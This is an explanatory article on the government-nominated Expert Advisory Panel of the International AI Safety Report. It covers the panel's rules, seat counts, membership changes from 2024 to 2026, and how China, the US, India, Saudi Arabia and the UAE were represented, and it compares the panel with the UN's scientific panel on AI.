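# National representatives on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report

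## What the panel is and how it fits into the report

The International AI Safety Report is a survey of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI systems that can carry out many different kinds of task (the models behind chatbots are the familiar case). It covers what these systems can do, what risks come with them, and which techniques exist for managing those risks. It makes no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, chairs the project, and independent researchers do the writing. Governments come in through the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of a little over thirty people who advise Bengio on the content. Each participating country nominates one person, and so do the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy. (The UN's Independent International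 Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members appear on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, is a separate body, though Bengio co-chairs that one too.)

### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 report

The report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the attending countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about the risks of "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the time. In the declaration, they resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks.

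A day later, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support an international report, that the UK had commissioned Bengio to chair it, and that the UK would supply the staff. The international report would summarise existing research and produce none of its own. It would also have an Expert Advisory Panel, with representatives "from countries attending the Summit and other partner countries". This wording left room for countries that had not attended, which helps explain who got a seat.

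"State of the Science" lasted three months as a name. On 1 February 2024 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, unveiled the panel together with Bengio during a trip to Canada. The press release, the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, also introduced a new title, the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. By January 2025 this had shrunk to the International AI Safety Report. The publications so far:

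- **17 May 2024:** interim report, a few days before the summit in Seoul
- **29 January 2025:** the 2025 report, ahead of the summit in Paris
- **15 October 2025:** first Key Update, on capabilities and what they imply for risk
- **25 November 2025:** second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management
- **3 February 2026:** the 2026 report, ahead of the summit in India

AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) gives the dates of the two updates, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* gives the date of the 2026 report. In the first of these short updates, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025, *International AI Safety Report*) explain that the field moves too fast for one publication a year.

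### Who does what

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures* (2024) sets the rules for the first report and divides the work among five parties. It came out on the same day as the panel's first membership list.

Bengio, as Chair, is ultimately responsible for the report and makes the final decisions on its scope, writers and wording. He appoints the writing group, which drafts the text, and the senior advisers, established researchers who give the writers direction and advice. The panel advises him on content. The secretariat convenes the panel, collates the members' comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It is based in the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), with some additional staff from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec.

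Outside reviewers are a sixth group, which the rules do not provide for. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on drafts of the 2025 report, as did civil society organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND. The interim report had no outside review on this scale. Its acknowledgements list five organisations, all based in the UK, and three individuals. When the interim report was published, the UK government promised in *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* that the full report would take evidence from industry and civil society.

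Governments choose the panel members but none of the other contributors, a distinction that official descriptions often blur. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts, which matches the names on the contributors' pages: the Chair, 33 panel members, 32 senior advisers and 30 people on the writing side (28 in the writing group, plus a scientific lead and a lead writer). Governments and international organisations had therefore picked about a third of the contributors. Yet the UK government's press release of the same day, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, described 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries" and the three international organisations, which is wrong for roughly two in three of them.

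So a person's nationality or employer doesn't show whether a government nominated them. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, were senior advisers to the 2025 report. Bengio chose them, and someone else held China's seat on the panel.

Two other official descriptions overstate the panel's role. At the launch in February 2024, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but under the rules their nominees comment on drafts written by the writing group. The UK government, on its page for the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, credits the panel with overseeing the work, but paragraph 16 of the rules gives that job to the Chair.

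The UK is a partial exception. It nominates one panel member like every other country, but it also picked the Chair, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, which under paragraph 27 advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers. No other government has a comparable position. In his forewords to the interim and 2025 reports, Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the UK agreed to give the scientists writing the report complete independence. In *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government undertook to provide the secretariat temporarily, until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home for it. The 2026 report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still lists a secretariat from the AI Security Institute and Mila.

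### How a country fills its seat

Paragraph 22 of the rules makes the panel an international advisory body to the Chair. Paragraph 23 gives a seat to each nation "present at the Bletchley Summit" and one to the United Nations, and makes participation depend on "nominations from nations". Under paragraph 28, the secretariat leads the panel's formation, working with the countries concerned. Paragraph 25 calls for a review of the membership after each AI Safety Summit.

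In practice, the secretariat asks a government for a name, the government decides whom to send, and the secretariat puts the list together. The Chair does not approve or decline nominees.

The rules also set no qualification, so a nominee need not be a scientist or have worked on AI. Nor do they require independence from the nominating government, which would have ruled out a good part of the first list, since it included officials from several ministries. They set no term of office and no procedure for replacing a member who leaves. By contrast, paragraphs 18 and 19 oblige the Chair to choose writers and senior advisers "in line with these objectives and principles", which include objectivity, impartiality and a breadth of views. The paragraphs on the panel have no equivalent clause. A general principle in paragraph 7 might still apply to the nominees. It calls for transparency about the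 interests of everyone who contributes, but it would not keep anyone off the panel.

The review clause is also loose. Paragraph 25 doesn't assign the review to anyone, and read literally it may hardly have applied again, because the later meetings had other names (the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris, the AI Impact Summit in India), though the drafters presumably meant the whole series. Membership did change over time, but the public record is patchy. The UK government's landing page for the panel, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), logs only one revision to the membership list after February 2024, dated 4 July 2025. By then, two editions of the report had come out with changes to the panel. The contributors' pages of each edition are a safer guide to who held a seat at a given time.

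It is also a little unclear how far the panel shaped its own rules. On its page for the 2025 report, the UK government says the Chair and the panel agreed on them. But it published the rules on the day it announced the panel, when some countries had not yet nominated anyone. Either the early nominees approved a text in advance or the agreement came afterwards. The rules covered only the two versions of the first report, and paragraph 14 required a review before any further report.

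Members have one duty that is not in the rules of February 2024. Alongside the membership list, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* states that the panel "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". Nominees therefore pass comments from their country to the Chair and also promote the report's findings at home. The government does not say how they should promote the findings or whether anyone checks that they do.

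### Counting the seats

Different documents give the panel 31, 32 or 33 members. Most of the disagreement disappears once one sees what each figure includes.

| Date | Countries | Organisations | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (rules and first list) | 30 | EU, UN | 32, two of them empty |
| May 2024 (interim report) | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
| January 2025 (2025 report) | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33 |
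| July 2025 (UK government list) | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33, two of them empty |
| February 2026 (2026 report) | 29 | EU, UN, OECD | 32 |

The figure of 31 comes from paragraph 23, which provides for 31 representatives of nations plus the UN's nominee. Only 30 countries were on the list, so the thirty-first "nation" is almost certainly the European Union. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) similarly lists the EU among the countries, alphabetically between China and France, and a note at the end extends the word "countries" to international organisations. If the EU is the thirty-first "nation", the rules agree with the press release of the same day, since 30 countries, the EU and the UN make 32.

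Two of the 32 national seats were still empty on 2 February 2024. ArnoldIT's *An International AI Panel* (2024), a blog post that preserves the list from that date, has "Awaiting nomination" beside Kenya and the Philippines. The government's announcement of "32 prominent international figures" therefore counted two people who had not yet been nominated. The blog's list has 33 lines because it has a second line for Canada, naming Bengio, but he was the Chair and held no national seat. Three months later, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed a member for each of the 32 seats, though Kenya's was interim.

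The OECD joined between May 2024 and January 2025, bringing the total to 33, although the February 2024 rules did not provide for an OECD seat. The UK government's list still had 33 entries in July 2025, but the representatives for Australia and the Philippines had yet to be named. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), lists the same three organisations and 29 nations, with the United States no longer included.

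The 30 countries were the 28 that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, plus Mexico and New Zealand, which were not original signatories. The EU also signed the declaration and received a seat. Mexico and New Zealand were on the panel from the first list onwards.

Mexico was evidently at Bletchley Park, because the UK's statement of 2 November 2023 about the report lists it among the countries represented. It is absent from the previous day's declaration, and was still absent when the UK government last updated the declaration's page in February 2025. New Zealand appears in neither document. It had a nominee on the panel by February 2024 but joined the declaration only on 23 October of that year, so it advised on the report for more than eight months before making the commitment that had led to it.

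New Zealand's seat is hard to reconcile with paragraph 23, which refers to nations "present" at the summit. Other documents use broader wording. The November 2023 statement allowed for "other partner countries", and the February 2024 press release describes the nominees as coming from nations that the UK had *invited*. Most likely, New Zealand was invited but didn't attend, or it joined the panel as a partner country, but none of these documents confirms either explanation.

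The UK government has written that "30 nations" agreed at Bletchley to build a shared understanding of frontier AI risks, and also that 30 countries sit on the panel. These are probably not the same thirty. The first figure seems to be based on the statement of 2 November, in which case it includes the EU but not New Zealand. The second figure includes New Zealand but not the EU.

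## Who sat on the panel

The table below lists the 33 members for the 2025 report, with the affiliations that Bengio and colleagues printed on the contributors' page in January 2025. Most of the affiliations are employers, and a few are job titles. The table includes only part of the two longest affiliations, Italy's and the UN's.

| Country or organisation | Printed affiliation | Member |
|---|---|---|
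| Australia | University of New South Wales | Bronwyn Fox |
| Brazil | Institute of Mathematics and Computer Sciences, University of São Paulo | André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho |
| Canada | Chief Science Advisor of Canada | Mona Nemer |
| Chile | Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María | Raquel Pezoa Rivera |
| China | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yi Zeng |
| France | National Coordination for Artificial Intelligence | Guillaume Avrin |
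| Germany | German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | Antonio Krüger |
| India | Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI, Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Balaraman Ravindran |
| Indonesia | Collaborative Research and Industrial Innovation in Artificial Intelligence (KORIKA) | Hammam Riza |
| Ireland | Research Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe |
| Israel | Israel Innovation Authority | Ziv Katzir |
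| Italy | Legal Expert, Italian Ministers Council's Presidency | Andrea Monti |
| Japan | Sony Group Corporation | Hiroaki Kitano |
| Kenya | Ministry of ICT & Digital Economy | Nusu Mwamanzi |
| Mexico | LobsterTel | José Ramón López Portillo |
| Netherlands | Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy | Haroon Sheikh |
| New Zealand | Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment | Gill Jolly |
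| Nigeria | Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy | Olubunmi Ajala |
| Philippines | CirroLytix | Dominic Vincent Ligot |
| Republic of Korea | Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering, Seoul National University | Kyoung Mu Lee |
| Rwanda | Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Crystal Rugege |
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi Authority for Data and Artificial Intelligence | Fahad Albalawi |
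| Singapore | Data Innovation and Protection Group, Infocomm Media Development Authority | Denise Wong |
| Spain | ELLIS Alicante | Nuria Oliver |
| Switzerland | Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research | Christian Busch |
| Türkiye | Turkish Ministry of Industry and Technology | Ahmet Halit Hatip |
| Ukraine | Expert Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine | Oleksii Molchanovskyi |
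| United Arab Emirates | Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, Prime Minister's Office | Marwan Alserkal |
| United Kingdom | Chief Scientific Adviser in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Chris Johnson |
| United States | U.S. Department of Commerce | Saif M. Khan |
| European Union | European AI Office | Juha Heikkilä |
| OECD | Director of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation | Jerry Sheehan |
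| United Nations | Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology | Amandeep Singh Gill |

The list that the UK government published on 4 July 2025 adds job titles, which often show what members do more clearly than their employers' names. Krüger is the German centre's chief executive, Katzir runs Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure, and Hatip is the Turkish ministry's director general for European Union and foreign relations. The list mistakenly describes Lee, the Korean member, as technical adviser to the "Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", repeating word for word the title of Ajala, the Nigerian member. Both the interim report and the 2025 report place Lee at Seoul National University.

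### Half of the national nominees worked for a government

The table below sorts the 30 national nominees by their printed affiliation and ignores any other posts they held. "Government" means a ministry or central government office, a public agency that carries out policy, or an official post as science adviser. Universities and research institutes form a separate group, even when the state funds them.

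| Group | Nominees | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 15 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, UAE, UK, US |
| Universities and research institutes | 8 | Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, Republic of Korea, Spain |
| Companies | 3 | Japan, Mexico, Philippines |
| Other bodies | 4 | Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine |

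Nine of the fifteen government nominees worked in ministries or central offices, and four, from Ireland, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, worked in agencies. The other two, Nemer and Johnson, were official science advisers. Jolly could also be counted as a science adviser, since the July 2025 list gives her title as chief science advisor at the New Zealand ministry. The EU, OECD and UN members were officials too, so 18 of the 33 people on the panel worked for a government or an intergovernmental body.

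Several of these placements are debatable. The Dutch council exists to advise the government and the Ukrainian committee sounds as if it does too, so one could fairly move both into the government group, making 17. Rwanda is harder to place because the interim report of May 2024 listed Rugege under a "National Center for AI and Innovation Policy", which sounds more like an arm of the state than the name printed eight months later. The name of KORIKA, the Indonesian body, refers to both research and industry. Moving all four into the government group would bring it to 19 of the 30.

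Research Ireland funds research and could also be counted as a research body, which would give 14 officials and nine researchers. Zeng is counted as a researcher here because the Chinese Academy of Sciences, though a state institution, does research. None of these choices changes the order of the groups. Officials are the largest, and people from universities and research institutes make up somewhat over a quarter of the national nominees.

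The count also depends on the date. Monti was listed under the University of Chieti-Pescara in the interim report of May 2024 and under the Italian prime minister's office in the full report of January 2025, and so counts as an academic in the first and an official in the second. Fox was at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, at the time of the interim report and at a university by the full report. López Portillo's company changed from Q Element to LobsterTel. All three kept their seats, which suggests that at least some governments had chosen a person rather than the holder of a particular post.

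Only governments could nominate people for the national seats, so a representative's company affiliation does not mean that the company had a seat. Ligot's entry names CirroLytix, but according to SAMENA Trends (2025), a telecoms trade magazine, the Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology nominated Ligot. Governments presumably also nominated Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, and López Portillo.

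### What "expert" means on this list

In the 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues describe all 96 contributors as AI experts, and the panel's name also includes the word "expert". The description clearly fits many of the panel's members. For example, Krüger runs a national AI research centre, and Ravindran works in a school of data science and AI.

For others, "expert" describes their role on the panel more than their training. Monti is listed as a legal expert, and Hatip works in international relations. They may know a great deal about AI, but their listed posts don't establish that, and the rules didn't require governments to show it.

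In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), Seoighe, listed on the contributors' page as Ireland's member, said he had worked as a conduit between the report and Ireland's AI experts. He named Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Alan Smeaton of Dublin City University. Of the three, only Leavy is among the report's 96 credited contributors. (Seoighe said she had joined the core writing group, but the contributors' page lists her as a senior adviser, which would mean that Bengio chose her, not Ireland.) One panel member could therefore represent several people, some of them uncredited, whose expertise was more relevant than the member's own.

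Seoighe's account is only about Ireland, so it is hard to say how many other members worked like this. It would be a sensible way for an official to work, since the report's topics range from biological weapons to the labour market and no one person could check all of it.

Some officials were also experts, and France's member, Avrin, is the clearest example. He coordinated the national AI strategy across ministries, from a post attached to the economy ministry. Announcing his appointment, the French government (2023) described him as an engineer with a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience, and as the first French AI expert to be qualified by Cofrac, the national accreditation body. He had previously led AI work at the national metrology and testing laboratory, where he developed methods for evaluating intelligent machines, work closely related to the subject of the report.

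A member's printed affiliation is therefore weak evidence of what they knew about AI, but better evidence of whom they answered to. At least half of the national nominees were civil servants or held comparable public posts, and civil servants, unlike professors, normally have to keep to the government's line. The list doesn't show whether any of them commented under instruction.

### Changes between May 2024 and February 2026

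Four lists cover the period from the interim report to the 2026 report. Twenty-four people are on all of them. The remaining nine seats changed hands at least once, or appeared or disappeared:

| Seat | May 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Bronwyn Fox | Awaiting nomination | Liming Zhu |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | Jonathan Collas (by elimination) |
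| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | Aoife McLysaght (inferred) |
| Kenya | Mary Kerema (interim) | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
| OECD | No seat | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |
| Philippines | Dominic Ligot | Dominic Ligot | Awaiting nomination | Leandro Angelo Aguirre (inferred) |
| UAE | Marwan Alserkal | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
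| UK | Angela McLean | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson |
| US | Saif M. Khan | Saif M. Khan | Abby Warren | No seat listed |

Almost everyone who advised on the interim report also advised on the full 2025 report. Johnson, the chief scientific adviser in the UK's science and technology department, replaced McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser. Mwamanzi replaced Kerema, whom the interim report had marked as a temporary nominee. The only other change was that the OECD joined.

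Six months later, in July 2025, four seats had new holders and two were empty. Kenya's seat had gone back to Kerema, this time without the "interim" label. The Philippine seat was vacant for a second time.

The 2026 list has to be pieced together from several sources. On their contributors' page, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name the countries and organisations on the panel but not the people, and refer readers to the report's website for the names. The author list that Bengio and colleagues submitted with the 2026 report includes all 32 nominees, in alphabetical order from Aguirre to Zhu, but doesn't show who nominated them. Twenty-eight of the 32 were also on the July 2025 list, so their seats can be taken from it, assuming that nobody switched. The four new names are Zhu, McLysaght, Aguirre and Collas.

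The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) lists Zhu, a research director at CSIRO's Data61, as the country's representative, and the government's page for the 2026 report does the same. With Zhu, Australia returned to having a representative from CSIRO, where Fox worked when the panel began.

That leaves three people for the seats of France, Ireland and the Philippines. Two can be matched with some confidence from their jobs. The Irish government's *Minister O’Donovan welcomes the appointment of Government Science Advisor* introduces McLysaght, a professor of genetics at Trinity College Dublin, as the state's science adviser and lists AI among the issues her office would help with. According to *Leandro Angelo Y. Aguirre*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Aguirre is a lawyer and has been deputy commissioner of the Philippine National Privacy Commission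 since 2018. Neither page mentions the panel, but it is hard to see which other seats these two could hold. Collas is matched to France only by elimination, without independent confirmation.

If the matches are right, a geneticist and a privacy lawyer took two of the open seats, which supports the point about the word "expert". Ireland seems to have kept its earlier approach of sending someone whose job is to bring scientific advice to government. McLysaght chairs the National Science Advice Forum, which has up to twelve specialists, and could presumably pass drafts to AI researchers as Seoighe did.

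Officials left more often than academics. Five of the 15 government nominees on the January 2025 list (those of France, Ireland, Kenya, the UAE and the US) were gone by the 2026 report, compared with one of the eight from universities and research institutes. The numbers are too small to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect if some seats were tied to particular jobs. The choice of successors also fits this explanation. Kerema worked in the same Kenyan ministry as Mwamanzi, Warren in the same US department as Khan, and Plonk was deputy director of the OECD directorate that Sheehan had led.

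Only the American seat disappeared. It still existed in July 2025, with a new holder. The first Key Update, which the UK government published that October, still put the number of nominating countries at 30, though it may have repeated the figure from the 2025 report. By 25 November, when the second Key Update came out, the UK government was crediting the same 32 nominees as in the 2026 report, none of them American. The membership was therefore settled at least ten weeks before the 2026 report appeared.

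No public list of panel members seems to exist yet for a third report. The July 2025 list is the last one the UK government is known to have published on its own site, and it is out of date for Australia, France, Ireland, the Philippines and the United States. The government now directs readers of its 2025 report page to the report's own website, where it says future editions will appear.

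## How China, the United States, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were represented

Between the interim report and the 2026 report, China, India and Saudi Arabia each had one representative, while the United States and the UAE each had two.

None of the five governments appears to have publicly explained its choice or said which ministry made it. The nominees' jobs are better documented, and for India and Saudi Arabia there is also some evidence of how the nominee or the government understood the role.

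### China

Yi Zeng is a professor of AI at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and as a board member of China's National Governance Committee for Next Generation Artificial Intelligence. He has also advised UNESCO and the World Health Organization on AI ethics, and he sat on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI, the temporary group that proposed the UN's scientific panel.

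Zeng's research covers AI safety and ethics as well as brain-inspired AI. In February 2025, two Beijing centres that he runs published an index of AI safety in 40 countries. The index ranked the United States first, the UK second and China third, according to Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety*. Later that year, Zeng and the British-based researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led a World Internet Conference programme that proposed a global framework for AI safety (China Daily, 2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh was also an informal reviewer of the 2026 report.

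It is harder to say whether Zeng spoke for the Chinese government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that Chinese academics are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership, and that many advise senior officials. (Singer later joined the writing group for the 2026 report.) The paper's example is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 mainly to represent China in international AI discussions. Its leaders say they have the government's support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but the exact relationship is unclear. Zeng's case is likewise unclear, because officials could easily have briefed him through the positions he held, but there is no public evidence that they did.

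One of the association's leading figures is Andrew Yao, the senior adviser from Tsinghua. Even after its launch, though, Zeng kept China's seat.

### The United States

The contributors' pages list Saif M. Khan under "U.S. Department of Commerce" without a job title. Seven weeks before the UK unveiled the panel, Khan testified to a House of Representatives committee as Senior Advisor to the Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies (Khan, 2023, *Statement of Saif Khan*). *Saif Khan*, a profile by the Institute for Progress, the think tank Khan later joined, instead gives Khan's title as Counselor for Critical and Emerging Technologies to the Secretary and describes Khan as the Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy. The profile has no dates, so it isn't clear which title Khan held at each stage of the panel's work. In either post, Khan directly advised a member of the president's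 cabinet.

Khan had a background in physics, law and semiconductor policy, and had worked at the National Security Council and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This was good preparation for reviewing the report's material on chips and computing power, but less obviously so for its chapters on training methods or bias.

The 2023 testimony also shows what an official in this post could know. The department was setting up the US AI Safety Institute, which would write guidelines for testing AI models. It was also preparing to survey American developers about how they kept their most advanced models safe, and it enforced the export controls on advanced chips, which it had tightened that October. An adviser at the centre of this work could have told the writers much about the direction of American policy, but also had to defend the department's positions, including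 some on issues where the United States and China openly disagreed.

Abby Warren had replaced Khan by July 2025, after the change of administration. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Abby Warren* describes her as Deputy General Counsel for AI and Technology, responsible for legal and policy issues in that area. The seat therefore moved from the Secretary's policy staff to the department's lawyers. The department has not said why. By November, the United States no longer had a seat on the panel.

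### India

Balaraman Ravindran heads the Department of Data Science and AI at IIT Madras, a public engineering university in Chennai. He has worked for three decades on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems through rewards. His background is the most clearly academic of the seven, but his IIT Madras staff page, *Professor Balaraman Ravindran*, describes his role on the panel as "Official representative of India". That phrase is stronger than "nominee", and the report's own contributors' pages don't use it.

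The same page lists more than a dozen committees for Indian public bodies. Ravindran chaired the group that drafted India's AI governance guidelines between 2023 and 2025, so for much of that time he was both advising Bengio on the evidence and helping to write India's policy. He also served on a deepfakes committee for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and a committee on AI in finance for the central bank. He chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI for the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026.

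The ministry's role in naming Ravindran is undocumented. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, reprinted most of the UK's press release on the panel's launch, which names the members from Japan, the UN and the UK but not the one from India. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, wrote a foreword to the 2026 report that doesn't mention the nomination. Ravindran's committee work makes him an unsurprising choice but doesn't show who chose him.

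Ravindran's public views are easier to find than those of the other nominees. In the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he rejects the complaint that the Indian summit had neglected safety, but argues that an exclusive focus on safety would have been counterproductive in the Global South, where AI could improve basic health care and schooling. He says that opening the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk" is the wrong way to frame it. He and his co-chairs from Brazil and Japan agreed from the start that regulation should not stifle adoption, which he says "has been India's stance as well".

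None of this means he was following instructions, since he may simply agree with a policy he helped write. Either way, the panel heard a view close to the Indian government's from someone with the standing of a leading researcher.

### Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Fahad Albalawi of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) represented Saudi Arabia. The UK government's list of July 2025 calls him "Senior AI Advisor", while his OECD profile, *Fahad Ali Albalawi*, lists him as "AI Chief Strategy Advisor" and classifies him as a government stakeholder. The contributors' page of the 2025 report gives only his affiliation, SDAIA. He is also a researcher, with a doctorate from UCLA, postdoctoral work at Imperial College London and patents in AI and process control. According to the OECD profile, he founded a start-up, Deep Horizon, to develop secure AI systems.

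The royal order that founded SDAIA, reproduced in Amlak's *Royal Decrees*, links it directly to the Saudi prime minister. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs SDAIA's board, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

Saudi coverage treats the authority, and through it the country, as the participant. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia contributes to preparing first international report on AI safety* (2025) says the kingdom presented "a set of recommendations on digital governance policies" for the report, and doesn't name Albalawi. A year later, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026* relayed a state news agency statement that the kingdom, "represented by" SDAIA, had taken part for a second year. If these accounts are accurate, Albalawi was at least partly passing on an institutional position, but they may be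 ordinary government publicity. Saudi Gazette also says that one of the report's aims is to develop regulatory policies, although the report's rules forbid policy recommendations.

The UAE's seat stayed in the same office when it passed from Marwan Alserkal to Noora AlMalek, although their printed affiliations differed. Alserkal's was the Prime Minister's Office in the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, and AlMalek's, by July 2025, was the Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office. SCAI's *Marwan Alserkal* places Alserkal in that same AI office, which was part of the Prime Minister's Office.

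Alserkal had worked on the UAE's data privacy law and AI ethics guidelines as a policymaker. AlMalek was an associate project manager, a more junior title than most on the list, and little else about the post is public. Both worked under Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, who has also been director general of the Prime Minister's Office since 2023, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* reports that in 2026 the government merged the AI office's responsibilities into a new authority, which Al Olama chairs and which reports to the Cabinet. It is unclear whether AlMalek still holds the seat.

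### What the nominees could contribute, and for whom

Zeng, Ravindran and Albalawi could have reviewed technical passages from their own knowledge. Khan, Warren and Alserkal had more to offer on regulation and on what their governments were doing. Their expertise is useful in a report that describes how states and companies manage risk, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a claim about model capabilities is sound.

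The four officials from the United States and the UAE worked for their governments, and Saudi Arabia presented its participation as SDAIA's. Zeng and Ravindran are harder to classify because a professor can switch between speaking as a scientist and speaking as a national representative. Neither could claim to speak for all of his country's researchers, and as far as is known, nobody had asked those researchers to choose him.

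A panel seat also mattered more to a country with few other contributors. In the 2025 report, nine of the 32 senior advisers worked at American universities, and several American companies reviewed drafts. China had two senior advisers and one company reviewer, the developer Zhipu. The UAE had one company reviewer, G42. Apart from the panel representatives, nobody credited in that edition was listed with an Indian or Saudi institution. American expertise would still have shaped much of the report without Khan, but Albalawi was Saudi Arabia's only visible participant.

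### How the UN chose its panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recruits its members very differently. The table draws on the United Nations' *FAQ* and, for the term of office, the United Nations Information Center's *Leila Minkara*.

| | Expert Advisory Panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | One name from each government | Open call; over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries |
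| Decision | The government concerned | The Secretary-General recommended 40 people and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 |
| Test of expertise | None | "Outstanding expertise in AI and related fields" |
| Limit per country | One | Two |
| Capacity | Government nominee | Personal |
| Conflicts of interest | General principle of transparency | Compulsory disclosure |
| Term | None set | Three years |
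| Task | Advise on drafts by other people | Produce an annual report |

The UN received about 65 applications for each place. It took region, gender and discipline into account, and gave "due consideration" to nominations from member states. When the General Assembly made the appointments, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

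Ravindran is the only national nominee from the Expert Advisory Panel among the UN panel's 40 members. Four other members have worked on the International AI Safety Report in other roles: Bengio, Hoda Heidari of the first report's writing group, and the senior advisers Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Amandeep Gill, who holds the UN's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat but isn't a panel member.

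Of the other four countries, China and the United States each have two nationals on the UN panel, and the UAE has one. The two Americans, professors Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel in a personal capacity, while their government has no nominee in Bengio's process. Saudi Arabia has a nominee in that process, but the United Nations lists no Saudi member on its panel. An open competition does not guarantee any country a place, so a government that wants to be certain of one has reason to prefer nomination.

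### The argument over government nomination

The main argument for letting governments choose their representatives is that they are more likely to use a report they had a part in. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who earlier negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says governments trust scientific bodies that respond to their priorities and may ignore those in which they have no involvement. But scientists need freedom from governments to be credible, so too much official involvement weakens their authority.

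The Saudi case gives this argument some support, since state bodies there publicised both editions as a national achievement. The United States is the obvious counterexample, because it filled its seat twice and then dropped off the list. A nomination seems to commit only the administration that made it, and perhaps only briefly. Publicity is also a weak form of buy-in, and the Saudi articles give no sign that the findings changed a policy.

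Critics of nomination worry most about independence, and Bengio may have been stricter about it with the people he appointed himself. The interim report lists Paul Christiano as a senior adviser, with a note that he contributed before taking a role at the US AI Safety Institute. By January 2025 he was no longer listed. The institute was part of the Commerce Department, where Khan worked while sitting on the panel. Pascale Fung's entry has a similar note about a move to Meta. These notes don't reflect a published rule, but they suggest that a government or company job counted as a complication for senior advisers, even though it was normal for panel members.

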